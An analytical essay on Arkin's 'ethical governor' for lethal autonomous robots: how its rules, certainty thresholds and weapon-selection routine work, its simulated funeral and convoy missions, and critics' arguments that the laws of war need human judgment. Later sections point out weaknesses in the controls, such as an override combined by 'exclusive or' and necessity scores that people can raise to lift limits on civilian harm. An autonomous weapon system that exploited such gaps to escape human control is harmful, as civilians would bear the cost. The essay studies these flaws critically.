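# Ethical governors for lethal robots and the objection that their rules presuppose human judgment

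## What was the ethical governor meant to do?

An ethical governor is software that sits between a military robot's control system and its weapons. Each time the control system generates a lethal action, the governor checks it against stored rules and allows, changes or blocks it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the idea between 2006 and 2009 with US Army funding. He took the rules from the laws of war and wanted robots to follow those laws more reliably than soldiers do. His critics doubt that such laws can work as rules for a machine to check. They think the rules give good results only because people use judgment in writing and applying them.

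### The legal terms

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has given it a task. A drone that a crew sends to patrol a road and attack any enemy military truck it recognizes is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that the crew steers onto a truck by video link is not.

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaty and customary rules on conduct in armed conflict. They apply to both drones and, among other things, forbid killing the truck's driver once he has climbed out with his hands up.

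Discrimination (lawyers usually say distinction) is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives. The crew may hit the truck if it is taking shells to the front, but not if it is taking a farmer's onions to market. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated, so the crew may have to let the shells go if they pass through a crowded market. Military necessity requires that force serve a legitimate military purpose, which rules out burning down the market the next day to punish the village. In Arkin's software, "military necessity" has the narrower meaning of a score from 1 to 5 for how much a given target matters to the mission.

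Rules of engagement are a military's orders for a particular operation about when its forces may or must use force. They are often stricter than the law. For example, a commander might forbid all strikes within 500 metres of a school, even those the law would allow. The rules can also require forces to fire, for instance on every enemy convoy that enters a marked zone. Arkin's governor lets a robot shoot only when such a requirement applies.

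### Arkin's project

Arkin directed Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Laboratory and had written a textbook on behavior-based robotics, which links what a robot senses fairly directly to what it does. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the US Army Research Office on a three-year project, Arkin (2009) described two tasks. One was a survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public, which closed in October 2007. Of the respondents, 56 percent objected to an autonomous robot taking human life, 66 percent wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 69 percent thought robots would make wars easier to start. The figures are a poor guide to public opinion because the typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties from the United States or Western Europe with a positive attitude to robots.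 This group would probably be friendlier to the idea than most people.

The other task was to build what Arkin called an artificial "conscience" for a robot, which led to the governor. He took the name from James Watt's steam engine governor, whose spinning weights swung outward as the engine sped up and closed the throttle, keeping the engine within safe bounds without anyone watching it. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) wanted a similar device to keep a robot within ethical bounds. They describe it as largely a "bolt-on" component. In their simulated missions, the robot's control system proposed attacking every enemy it identified, and the governor restrained it.

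The analogy makes the project seem a little simpler than it is. An engine's speed is a single quantity, and its maker can set the limit in advance. But whether an attack is lawful depends on what the target is, who is nearby and what the attack would gain.

The governor was one part of a larger architecture. Park, in *Ronald C. Arkin*, a summary of Arkin's 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* for the legal site Just Security, lists four components:

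- Ethical behavioral control limits which actions the robot can select in the first place.
- The ethical governor reviews the selected action before the robot carries it out.
- The ethical adaptor restricts the robot after an attack has had a bad outcome.
- The responsibility advisor tells operators and commanders what they will have to answer for, and makes them accept it.

Arkin's group built prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions.

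The adaptor keeps a running number that its designers call guilt, though they note that the robot feels nothing. After each strike, the robot compares its estimate of the actual damage with the forecast it made beforehand. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the number rises. As it rises, the software switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. The number cannot fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes.

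In one simulated mission, a guided bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building, though the robot had predicted neither. The robot's guilt came to 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, against a ceiling of 100 at which every weapon is disabled. Each dead civilian added 1 point. Civilian casualties were one level higher than expected, which added 50 points, and building damage was also one level higher, which added 25. The total was multiplied by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance; a more important mission would have produced less guilt for the same deaths. Arkin and colleagues state that they chose these numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism runs, so anyone who fielded such a robot would have to choose values suitable for real use.

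The responsibility advisor was a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that fully autonomous robots are unethical in war because someone must be responsible for a possible war crime, and no one could fairly bear that responsibility. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, thought engineers could solve this by making the assignment of responsibility explicit. Before launch, the operator must inspect every rule that authorizes killing on that mission and tick a box to accept each one. Responsibility also falls on the people who write the rules and on those who translate them into a form the machine can use. Only a human commander may set a prohibition aside, after a warning from the system and on the commander's own responsibility.

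The aim was for robots to behave more ethically in battle than soldiers can. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin was convinced that this was possible and that fewer civilians would die as a result, though he did not expect robots to behave perfectly. He relied on surveys of how American troops had behaved in Iraq and on the differences between a machine and a frightened person. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. It does not feel anger or panic. It could carry sensors that see through walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than any person. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency under stress to interpret new information to fit existing beliefs, which Arkin thought had helped lead the USS Vincennes, an American warship, to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot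 working alongside soldiers could also report their violations, which might make the soldiers behave better.

Some of these advantages are more certain than others. An army can decide to treat a robot as expendable, but whether the robot will avoid misreading a scene depends on its perception software. Arkin listed finding better ways to tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained, and he said it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. He also assumed that armies would deploy autonomous robots whatever he did, and saw his work as a way to restrain them.

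### The objection

Just Security printed comments from two lawyers alongside Park's summary. Philip Alston, a former UN investigator of extrajudicial killings, called the book pathbreaking but rejected its premise that the laws of war can be reduced to programmable formulae, which he considered far more problematic than Arkin's work would suggest. Sarah Knuckey, a human rights lawyer, pointed out that lawyers had spent a decade in heated debate over what distinction means and when a civilian counts as taking a direct part in hostilities.

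These comments reflect a more general objection, that rules depend on human judgment. A soldier can obey "Attack only fighters" only after working out who the fighters are. People use judgment to write a rule, to describe a situation in the rule's terms, and to correct the rule when it goes wrong. If a machine gets good results from the rules, those results depend on judgment that people exercised elsewhere, and will last only as long as people keep exercising it.

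The word "judgment" covers at least three acts here. The first is classifying a situation. A man with a rifle beside the road that the drone patrols may be a sentry or a herdsman guarding his goats, and the rule about fighters can't be applied until someone or something has determined which he is. The second is weighing harms and gains. If a clearly military truck loaded with shells is in a crowded market, somebody has to decide how many shoppers' lives destroying the shells is worth. The third is noticing that a rule gives the wrong result. Suppose the rules of engagement forbid any strike near a clinic, and an enemy mortar crew sets up beside it to shell a column of refugees. The drone classifies everything correctly, applies the rule correctly and holds its fire. Recognizing that the rule now protects the wrong people requires considering its purpose.

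Arkin's design leaves classification to the robot's perception system. Arkin and colleagues assume that accurate target discrimination will become possible, though they concede that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations. The design does the weighing with values that people enter in advance. It leaves misfires mostly to people: a commander can override a prohibition, and an operator's criticism can raise the adaptor's guilt value. The adaptor's own check catches bad forecasts but not bad rules. If a strike kills exactly as many civilians as the software predicted, the check detects no problem, even if permitting the strike was wrong.

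Arkin does not deny that people must supply judgment, but his approach in effect depends on their supplying nearly all of it before the mission starts. His critics think too much of it has to come at the moment of attack, when the robot may be on its own.

### Weapons that select their own targets today

Arkin thought in 2009 that robots able to identify and engage targets without supervision might well be serving beside soldiers within twenty to thirty years. Simpler weapons already used lethal force autonomously to some degree. Arkin and colleagues mention land mines, cruise missiles and the Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). A radar can be identified largely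 by its signal, but soldiers and trucks emit nothing that identifies them as easily, so the newer weapons use AI to pick them out.

The best-documented case is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it). Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat and keeps refining it despite civilian casualties (CSIS, 2026). Much of the evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war, but some of it is physical. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found no parts for an operator's radio link, but they did find enough computing power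 on board to run AI software for perception and decision-making.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut in 2024, probably the first such deaths. This seems to have been an exception. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI in Ukrainian systems handles particular functions, such as recognizing a target or steering the last stretch of a flight, and typically does not find, select and engage targets on its own. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said in November 2026 that armed drones around the world had struck independently in select instances, without any widespread rollout. The Geneva talks that month ended with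 an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

Other countries are testing similar machines. In January 2026, a small drone over a Swedish test range spotted several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and bombed it, while a standby pilot did not intervene. Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the software relied on a map that people had drawn.

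No army or manufacturer has publicly described a weapon in service that carries a governor of Arkin's kind. The restraints in these accounts are mainly geographic limits, like the Swedish map. Near Bakhmut, too, people selected the area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying of that system, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". When a weapon is used this way, whoever marks out the area has in practice classified everyone inside it as a target before the drones take off.

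## How does the governor decide whether a robot may fire?

Arkin and two of his students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, had a prototype of the governor running by 2009. It controlled access to the weapons of a simulated drone in MissionLab. The software turned what the drone sensed into short true-or-false statements and compared them with a list of constraints. If the constraints required an attack, it searched for a weapon and an aiming point that would keep expected civilian harm under a limit.

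### The formal aim

Arkin's group writes ρ for the response that the robot's control system proposes in a given situation. With U as the set of all unethical lethal responses, the governor has to ensure that

ρ ∉ U

for every response the robot carries out. In words, nothing the robot does may belong to the set of unethical lethal actions. If the control system proposes something from that set, the governor replaces it with the "null response", which means holding fire. In a later account, Arkin and colleagues also let the governor substitute some other, acceptable response.

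Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, quotes Arkin's technical definition, under which lethal behavior is ethical if it satisfies a given set of constraints, C, in every situation the robot can discern. People derive C from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A robot can therefore meet this definition and still kill someone it should have spared, if C lacks a necessary rule or the sensors miss a child behind a wall.

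### What a constraint contains

Each constraint is a small record. The team's main example protects cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

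Another field sorts constraints by legal principle, such as discrimination or proportionality, so that the software can process them in order. The software evaluates only the logical form, not the descriptions, which are for human readers. The logical form is true when the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

The full description bans attacks on cultural property, but the logical form bans attacks on anything near a cultural landmark, so it would protect a tank parked beside a museum. Someone on the team made that change, probably because a bomb aimed at the tank could hit the museum. Someone also has to decide which places count as landmarks and how many metres count as "proximity", because the constraint specifies neither.

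The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which rarely change, and two people must authorize any change to them. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. All obligations to fire come from the rules of engagement, while prohibitions can come from either source. An activity flag lets people switch a constraint on or off without deleting it.

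In the prototype, the logical forms are simple combinations of true-or-false statements. Philosophers have developed "deontic" logic for reasoning about duties and permissions, but Arkin and colleagues considered it unnecessary because the laws of war and rules of engagement state relatively clearly what they require and forbid. Their claim is plausible for a rule about a marked building but much less so for a rule against "excessive" civilian harm, which the prototype handles with a separate routine.

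### How the robot's observations become evidence

Before the governor can apply its constraints, a component called the evidence generator must turn camera images and other information into statements such as "the target is within a kill zone" (an area where the mission's rules allow the robot to attack) or "the target is near a medical facility". It draws on the robot's perception system, the proposed action, the mission's geographical limits and any reports received over the military's information network.

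The generator posts these statements on the "evidence blackboard", a shared store that the rest of the governor can read. The constraint interpreter, a small logic program written in Lisp, retrieves the active constraints and works out which are true given the statements on the blackboard. If the result rules out the attack, the interpreter signals the lethality permitter, the gateway between the control system and the weapons, to block the shot. The robot's planning system receives the reason so that it or a human commander can plan something else. The process restarts each time the control system sends the governor a proposed action.

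Arkin's group intended the governor as a second check on every lethal action. It checks compliance with the rules more than it checks the facts, because it relies on the same perception system as the control system. If that perception system mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, both will use the wrong identification unless an outside report corrects it.

### The main algorithm

The governor checks five things in order, and the robot fires only if all of them hold.

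| What must hold | Where the input comes from | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has authorized lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has accepted responsibility | The commander and operator, before the mission | The algorithm does not run |
| The robot is certain enough of the target's classification | The perception system supplies the certainty; people set the threshold | The robot holds fire and may look more closely |
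| No active prohibition is true | Both databases, compared with the blackboard | The robot holds fire, reports and replans |
| At least one active obligation to fire is true | The rules of engagement, compared with the blackboard | The robot holds fire and continues its mission |
| Some weapon and release position keep civilian harm within the limit | Weapon data, the target's necessity score, and estimates of who and what is nearby | The robot holds fire |

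For the test of certainty, the perception system gives each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty, λ. People set a threshold, τ, for each class before the mission, and the robot does not respond with force if λ is below τ. Suppose a drone classifies a man as a combatant with a certainty of 0.85. That would meet a threshold of 0.8, but a threshold of 0.9 would prevent the drone from firing unless its certainty rose. If λ is an accurate probability, about one in ten of the people classified as combatants with a certainty of exactly 0.9 will not be combatants. A higher threshold spares more of these people but also lets more real combatants go. The algorithm specifies neither where to set the threshold nor how a perception system could produce a trustworthy λ.

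The governor blocks an attack if even one prohibition is true. If none is, a single true obligation is enough to call for the attack. If the people who write the constraints forget an obligation, the robot is too cautious, but if they forget a prohibition, it may kill people it should have spared. Missing facts can have the same effect as a missing prohibition. If nobody has marked a cemetery on the drone's map and its sensors do not recognize the graves, no statement about a landmark reaches the blackboard, and the prohibition presumably stays false.

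Requiring an obligation to attack is unusual. A soldier whose orders merely permit an attack can decide against it. Arkin and colleagues wanted more than permission partly because an explicit list of required attacks makes it easier to establish who is responsible for them. The requirement makes the robot fire less often, but it also means that the robot must attack when an obligation holds and neither a prohibition nor the proportionality routine prevents it. The algorithm has no step for sparing someone whom the rules allow the robot to kill.

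If a target the robot has already identified surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, a special branch of the software changes the person's status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. The branch depends on an earlier component to recognize the surrender. That component must distinguish a man who drops his rifle to raise his hands from one who drops it to pick up a grenade, though the two look alike for a second or so.

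### Choosing a weapon

Once an obligation holds and no prohibition applies, the governor still has to find an acceptable way to attack. A component called the collateral damage estimator searches for one as follows:

1. Select the weapon that is most effective against this kind of target.
2. Consider the positions from which releasing it would neutralize the target, and discard any that would break a prohibition, for instance because the blast would damage a hospital.
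3. Estimate the "carnage" from each remaining position and keep the position with the least.
4. Compare that carnage with the limit for the target's military necessity. If it is acceptable, return this weapon and position.
5. If it is too high, or if no lawful position exists, move to a less effective weapon and repeat. If no weapons are left, block the attack.

The team uses "carnage" to mean the estimated damage to buildings and casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces. The published algorithm has no formula for adding these together, so it does not specify how to weigh a ruined house against a death.

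The limit comes from a table that sets the collateral damage allowed at each of five levels of military necessity. Damage is rated none, low, medium or high. At necessity level 1, the robot may attack only if it expects no collateral damage. Level 2 allows up to low damage, levels 3 and 4 both allow up to medium, and level 5 allows up to high.

The team called these values purely hypothetical, but even as an illustration the table leaves a lot undecided. It gives no figure for where "low" ends, so a reader can't tell whether three civilian deaths count as low or medium. It also sets no upper limit at necessity 5, so the proportionality check cannot block an attack on such a target because of the number of civilian deaths, and only the prohibitions can. Whether any such table could be justified is a question for lawyers and moral philosophers as much as for engineers.

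The routine minimizes carnage among the release positions for each weapon it tries, but it starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that meets the limit. Suppose a bomb would cause medium damage to civilians near a level-3 target, while a smaller missile would destroy the same target and harm no civilians. If the bomb is more effective, the routine tests it first and, because the damage is within the limit, never tests the missile.

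This falls short of the principle the routine is supposed to implement. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers may not simply tolerate civilian deaths as a side effect of a legitimate attack, but must also try to reduce them. Arkin's group calls this requirement the Principle of Double Intention and takes it to mean reducing noncombatant casualties "as far as possible". The routine reduces them only as far as possible with the most effective acceptable weapon. A programmer could fix this by making the routine compare all the weapons before choosing, but would then need to decide how much effectiveness to give up for each life saved. Trying the most effective weapon first avoids that decision by always favouring effectiveness within the limit.

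In the team's 2009 listing, the main algorithm went straight from optimizing proportionality to engaging the target, even though the weapon routine could return a failure. The later version by Arkin and colleagues has an explicit branch that stops the robot from firing if it cannot achieve proportionality.

### The funeral

The team tested the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone that followed a set flight path and searched for groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. It could attack only inside two kill zones, one containing a cemetery and the other a hospital and an apartment building. No important targets were known to be in the area, so the team gave the targets a military necessity of 2.

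In one mission, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the control system proposes an attack. The evidence generator records that the target is a "muster" (a gathering of soldiers), that the drone has identified it, that it is inside a kill zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark. The software counts a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on attacking near one applies. The governor blocks the attack without considering obligations or weapons.

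The mission is loosely based on a real decision. In July 2006, American forces in southern Afghanistan watched more than 100 Taliban fighters gather in a cemetery, probably to bury men killed earlier that day, according to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*. They considered attacking but decided against it. NBC News, which had published a leaked photograph of the gathering, reported that officers wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone but that the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. The military gave no explicit reason in its statement, saying only that commanders chose not to strike "at that specific location and time" and that coalition forces held themselves to a higher moral standard than their enemies.

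Arkin and colleagues treated the decision as "ground truth" and attributed it to the protection of cultural property under the laws of war. The actual policy seems to have been less strict. CBS News also reported that Defense Department officials did not promise always to avoid religious and cultural sites, because militants often took cover in them. The prototype's prohibition has no exception for such cases, so it would protect a gun battery among the graves as well as the mourners, unless people overrode it.

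Suppose the same mourners are instead standing on an open road half a mile from the cemetery, still inside the kill zone. The team published three prohibitions for these missions. The drone may not attack outside the mission boundaries, and it may not attack cultural property or civilian hospitals. None of these applies on the road. The rules of engagement oblige the drone to attack the group, and if no civilians are nearby, the proportionality routine does not block the attack, so the drone fires.

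The team printed only some of the active constraints, so an unprinted one could have protected funerals. But the governor's stated reason for holding fire was the cemetery, and none of the evidence the team listed refers to a funeral. Under the printed constraints alone, the governor would have let the robot fire on the same mourners if they had gathered half a mile away.

This would not obviously be the wrong result. Attending a funeral does not turn fighters into civilians, so an attack on the road might be lawful. Whether it would match the American commanders' decision depends on why they held back. If they did so because of the cemetery, they might have attacked on the road. If they thought it indecent to bomb a funeral, they would have held back there too. If they worried that relatives of the dead were in the crowd, the drone would need to distinguish the relatives from the fighters.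 The simulated drone reached the same result as the commanders, but that doesn't show it would do so for the same reasons in the next case.

### The convoy

In the other mission, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and an obligation requires it: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The governor therefore starts selecting a weapon.

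The team's figures for a convoy of two to four vehicles were as follows:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of structural damage | Radius of combatant casualties | Radius of noncombatant casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 feet | 0.5 feet | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 feet | 10 feet | 20 feet |
| GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb | 90% | 500 feet | 1,000 feet | 2,000 feet |

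These numbers are hypothetical as well. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, so the routine began with the bomb. It rejected a release position from which the blast would damage the hospital, because that would break a prohibition. It also rejected positions that would damage the apartment building, because the necessity of the target did not justify so much harm. It then found a position that left both buildings standing and kept noncombatant casualties low, though the people in the taxi might still die. No position for the bomb would have eliminated the risk to noncombatants, but the target's score allowed low collateral damage, so the governor approved the attack.

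A Hellfire might well have spared the taxi, because its radius for noncombatant casualties is a hundredth of the bomb's. It is also much less likely to stop the convoy, but the drone had four of them. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. A commander could reasonably ask whether raising that to 90 percent with the bomb is worth the lives of the people in the taxi. The routine doesn't make this comparison, because the bomb has already met the limit.

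Oddly, a higher necessity score can also lead the routine to choose a more harmful weapon. With a score of 2, the drone used the bomb, although it also carried the less harmful Hellfire. If someone had entered 1 instead, the table would have forbidden any collateral damage, and the routine would have rejected the bomb and tried the Hellfire. The drone could then have attacked the convoy without endangering the taxi, provided that the software accepts a weapon with a 20 percent chance of success.

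The people in the apartment building may not have been safe either. The team reported that the building would escape structural damage, but by its own figures such damage extends 500 feet from the impact, while noncombatant casualties extend to 2,000 feet. The mission description gives no distances, so it is unclear whether the residents were more than 2,000 feet away or the software assumed that the walls would protect them. The team's statement that casualties would remain low depends on which is true.

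The routine does not compare attacking now with waiting. If the convoy is about to drive past the taxi into open country, a pilot might hold fire for two minutes. The governor holds fire only if the current attack fails one of its tests, and this attack passed them all.

### What the operator can change

The operator goes through five steps in the responsibility advisor before a mission. The operator first logs in with a name, a military identification number and the date of the last training, which the software verifies, and then selects a mission that a commander has already approved. The third step is the checklist of obligations, which comes with related cases from the news. The operator then reviews any prohibitions that have changed since the training and, finally, types a name to accept responsibility. The advisor then passes the constraints to the governor.

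During the mission, people can override the governor. One operator can stop an attack at once, but releasing a weapon that the governor has blocked requires separate authorizations from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read each violated constraint and check it off, and the system then notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advised against overriding a block and thought it might be wise to leave that option out, in which case people could only prevent shots.

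The override's logic is designed less carefully than the procedure for using it. The software combines the governor's permission and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", which enables the weapon when exactly one of them is on. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator switches on the override to stop it. If the drone then moves closer to a hospital and the governor withdraws its permission while the override is still on, the weapon is enabled. The two-person rule would have to prevent this. Separate "stop" and "release" commands would be safer.

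People can also change the result without an override, because the military that wants the convoy destroyed sets the convoy's necessity score, the certainty threshold and the borders of the kill zone. This weakens the comparison with Watt's steam engine. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) argues that the comparison overlooks a conflict of interest for the robot's designer or operator, which the original governor did not involve, and that this conflict makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design. An engine's owner generally wants it to stay within safe limits, but a commander under pressure may want looser limits.

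Armies already use procedures such as two-person authorization to restrain people who want to act quickly, so "impossible" seems too strong. But those procedures cover only part of Arkin's design. Firing against a prohibition takes two people and triggers a report. The published procedure includes no similar report when someone enters 5 instead of 2 for a target's necessity, even though that can remove the limit on civilian harm.

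### What the simulation tested

Arkin described the missions as a way to evaluate the governor's "feasibility", and in that respect they succeeded. They showed that a program can store a rule about cemeteries, connect it to a description of a scene and stop a weapon in time. They also showed that the weapon routine can search many release positions and find one that satisfies all the constraints, and that the software can report which rule blocked an attack.

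In the conclusions of a 2007 report, which Schneier (2008) reprinted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin had listed turning international protocols into a form that machines can use among the "daunting problems" ahead. The prototype did this for a few rules, which was some progress. However, the three prohibitions that the team printed all concern places. People can mark hospitals, cemeteries and mission boundaries on a map in advance, but they can't mark who will surrender or which villager will pick up a rifle.

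The team chose both the scenes and the constraints, and the published account works through two missions without reporting an error rate. In a harder test, military lawyers and experienced officers would say what they would do in many scenes that the designers had not seen, and the testers would count how often the governor's decisions matched theirs. Some scenes would include an out-of-date map or two conflicting rules. No soldiers faced the same scenes, so the simulation is not evidence for Arkin's hope that robots would behave better than soldiers do.

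In a similarly modest test of the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues had not yet established whether such advice makes people follow the laws of war more closely. They called their work "proof of concept only" and warned that its constraints would not necessarily match what is needed on a battlefield.

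The simulation also did not test whether a drone can recognize enemy forces. The mourners and the convoy existed only in MissionLab, and in both missions the governor began its checks after the drone had correctly identified them as the enemy.

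## Can the line between fighter and civilian be written as a test?

Arkin's governor relies on the robot's perception system to identify who is a fighter and to supply a measure of certainty. Arkin's group called it "a major assumption" of their research that this identification could be accurate despite the fog of war. They also wanted the governor to revise the certainty using reports from the military's information network, but they had not yet chosen a method.

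The assumption holds only if the law draws a line that a machine can apply and the machine can detect the facts that put a person on one side of it.

### What the law requires

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that the United States has signed but not ratified. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to certain categories of fighters. The largest category is the armed forces of a party to the conflict, which include any organized group under a command responsible to that party. Another is inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invading army. Anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

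Software could apply a negative definition if it could recognize every category on the list. It would treat everyone else as a civilian, and the rule about doubt would give it a default. But the list describes relationships. Whether a man with a rifle belongs to an armed group depends on who commands him, which a camera cannot see. Uniforms help, and the Protocol requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack or prepare to attack. But it makes an exception for situations where they cannot. A fighter then keeps his legal status if he carries his weapon openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for it. Where herdsmen carry rifles to guard against thieves, an openly carried rifle is weak evidence that a man is a fighter.

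People can also cross the line in seconds. Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Fighters gain protection under Article 41, which forbids attacks on those who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. The ban covers anyone whose condition the attacker recognizes or should recognize, so it still applies when an attacker overlooks an obvious white flag.

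Sometimes the deciding fact lies outside the scene. Article 42 protects a pilot who parachutes from an aircraft in distress, but not a paratrooper. The two may look the same on the way down, so an observer has to know what happened to the aircraft to tell them apart.

### What counts as taking a direct part

No treaty defines "a direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, consulted experts for several years and published its own interpretation in 2009. According to the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, an act must meet three conditions:

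- It is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects that the law protects from attack.
- It causes this harm directly, in one causal step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- Its purpose is to support one side in the conflict by harming the other.

The ICRC's examples show how much an observer has to know before applying this test, even though it looks like a checklist that a governor could store. The purpose requirement is easier for a machine to apply than one might expect, because "purpose" means the objective purpose of the act and, except in extreme cases, not what the person is thinking. Almost all the experts agreed that soldiers cannot reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation.

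A civilian driving a truck full of ammunition to an active firing position at the front, for example, is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities and may be targeted, but he is not if he is driving the same load from a factory to a port. The truck is a lawful target on both journeys, but on the way to the port the attacker has to count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. A driver who does not know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb also keeps his protection. All three drivers look alike from above, so an observer can distinguish them only by knowing where the truck is going or, in the last case, what the driver knows.

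Human shields are even harder to classify. In street fighting, a civilian who gives fighters physical cover may be taking a direct part in hostilities. The experts discussed a woman who hid two gunmen behind her robe while they fired. If she instead stood on the roof of an arms depot to deter an air strike, the ICRC would not usually count this as direct participation, because she would make the strike harder to justify legally without physically obstructing it. Her classification therefore depends partly on the attacker's weapon. The experts could not agree on when voluntary shielding counts as direct participation.

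A test would also have to settle when participation ends. Suppose that two men plant a roadside bomb at night and are hoeing a field the next morning. If one of them did this as a one-off, the ICRC would say that he regained his protection when he put away his equipment and went back to other activities. He loses it again if he plants another bomb, a pattern lawyers call the "revolving door" of civilian protection. But if the other man has a continuing combat role in an armed group, the enemy may attack him in the field. The two men differ only in that one has this role, and the ICRC's experts repeatedly pointed out how difficult that is to establish in practice.

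The ICRC concedes that whether someone is on the way to or from a hostile act depends on factors that "cannot be comprehensively described in abstract terms". This is strong evidence against a complete written test, because the ICRC had just spent years trying to write one. The ICRC also thinks that its three conditions permit a reliable distinction. Both statements can be true if an informed person can use the conditions to know what to look for, even though they don't list every fact that would satisfy them. A governor would also need a way to get from the facts to the statement "this man is taking a direct part".

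Lawyers also disagree about the test itself. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach with the one in the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*. A programmer who encodes either approach takes a side, so someone with legal authority has to choose between them first.

### Sharkey's three missing components

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argued that robots lacked three things they would need to comply with the duty of discrimination. Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wanted a ban on autonomous lethal targeting. The first thing missing was adequate sensors, since cameras, lasers and infrared devices might show that something was human, but not much else. The second was a definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. The third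 was common sense and awareness of the battlefield, which he thought a robot would lack even if it could tell uniformed soldiers from civilians.

Sharkey's example was the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars. It compares a radar signal with a database and dives onto the radar if it is not a friendly one. He pointed out that the drone cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. The example is good, but it differs slightly from the problem of telling fighters from civilians. An enemy air-defence radar on a school roof could still be a military objective, and the attacker would have to decide whether destroying it was worth the harm to the children. The Harpy may identify the radar correctly and still lack the information most important to that decision.

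Sharkey objected that the governor is only a "back-end system". It has no sensors of its own, so it relies on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed. It could not by itself distinguish "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. He was right, and Arkin's own description of the design supports him. But he was wrong to say that it has no inference engine, because the prototype's constraint interpreter was one. It could infer that an attack near the cemetery was forbidden, but not whether the people there were soldiers.

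The three parts of Sharkey's argument have not held up equally well. On sensors, he predicted that robots might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within fifty years, or by 2062. It has taken much less time. Russia's V2U was using onboard AI to find targets in 2025, and the drone in the Swedish test of January 2026 picked out an armoured engineering vehicle from several objects.

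Sharkey compared a program to a knitting pattern, because a computer can carry out any procedure written down in enough detail. The law contains no such procedure for identifying civilians, and better cameras would not supply one. However, recognition software no longer needs a written definition, because engineers train it on large numbers of labelled images until it learns to reproduce the labels. This weakens Sharkey's conclusion, since a machine might learn a distinction that nobody can spell out.

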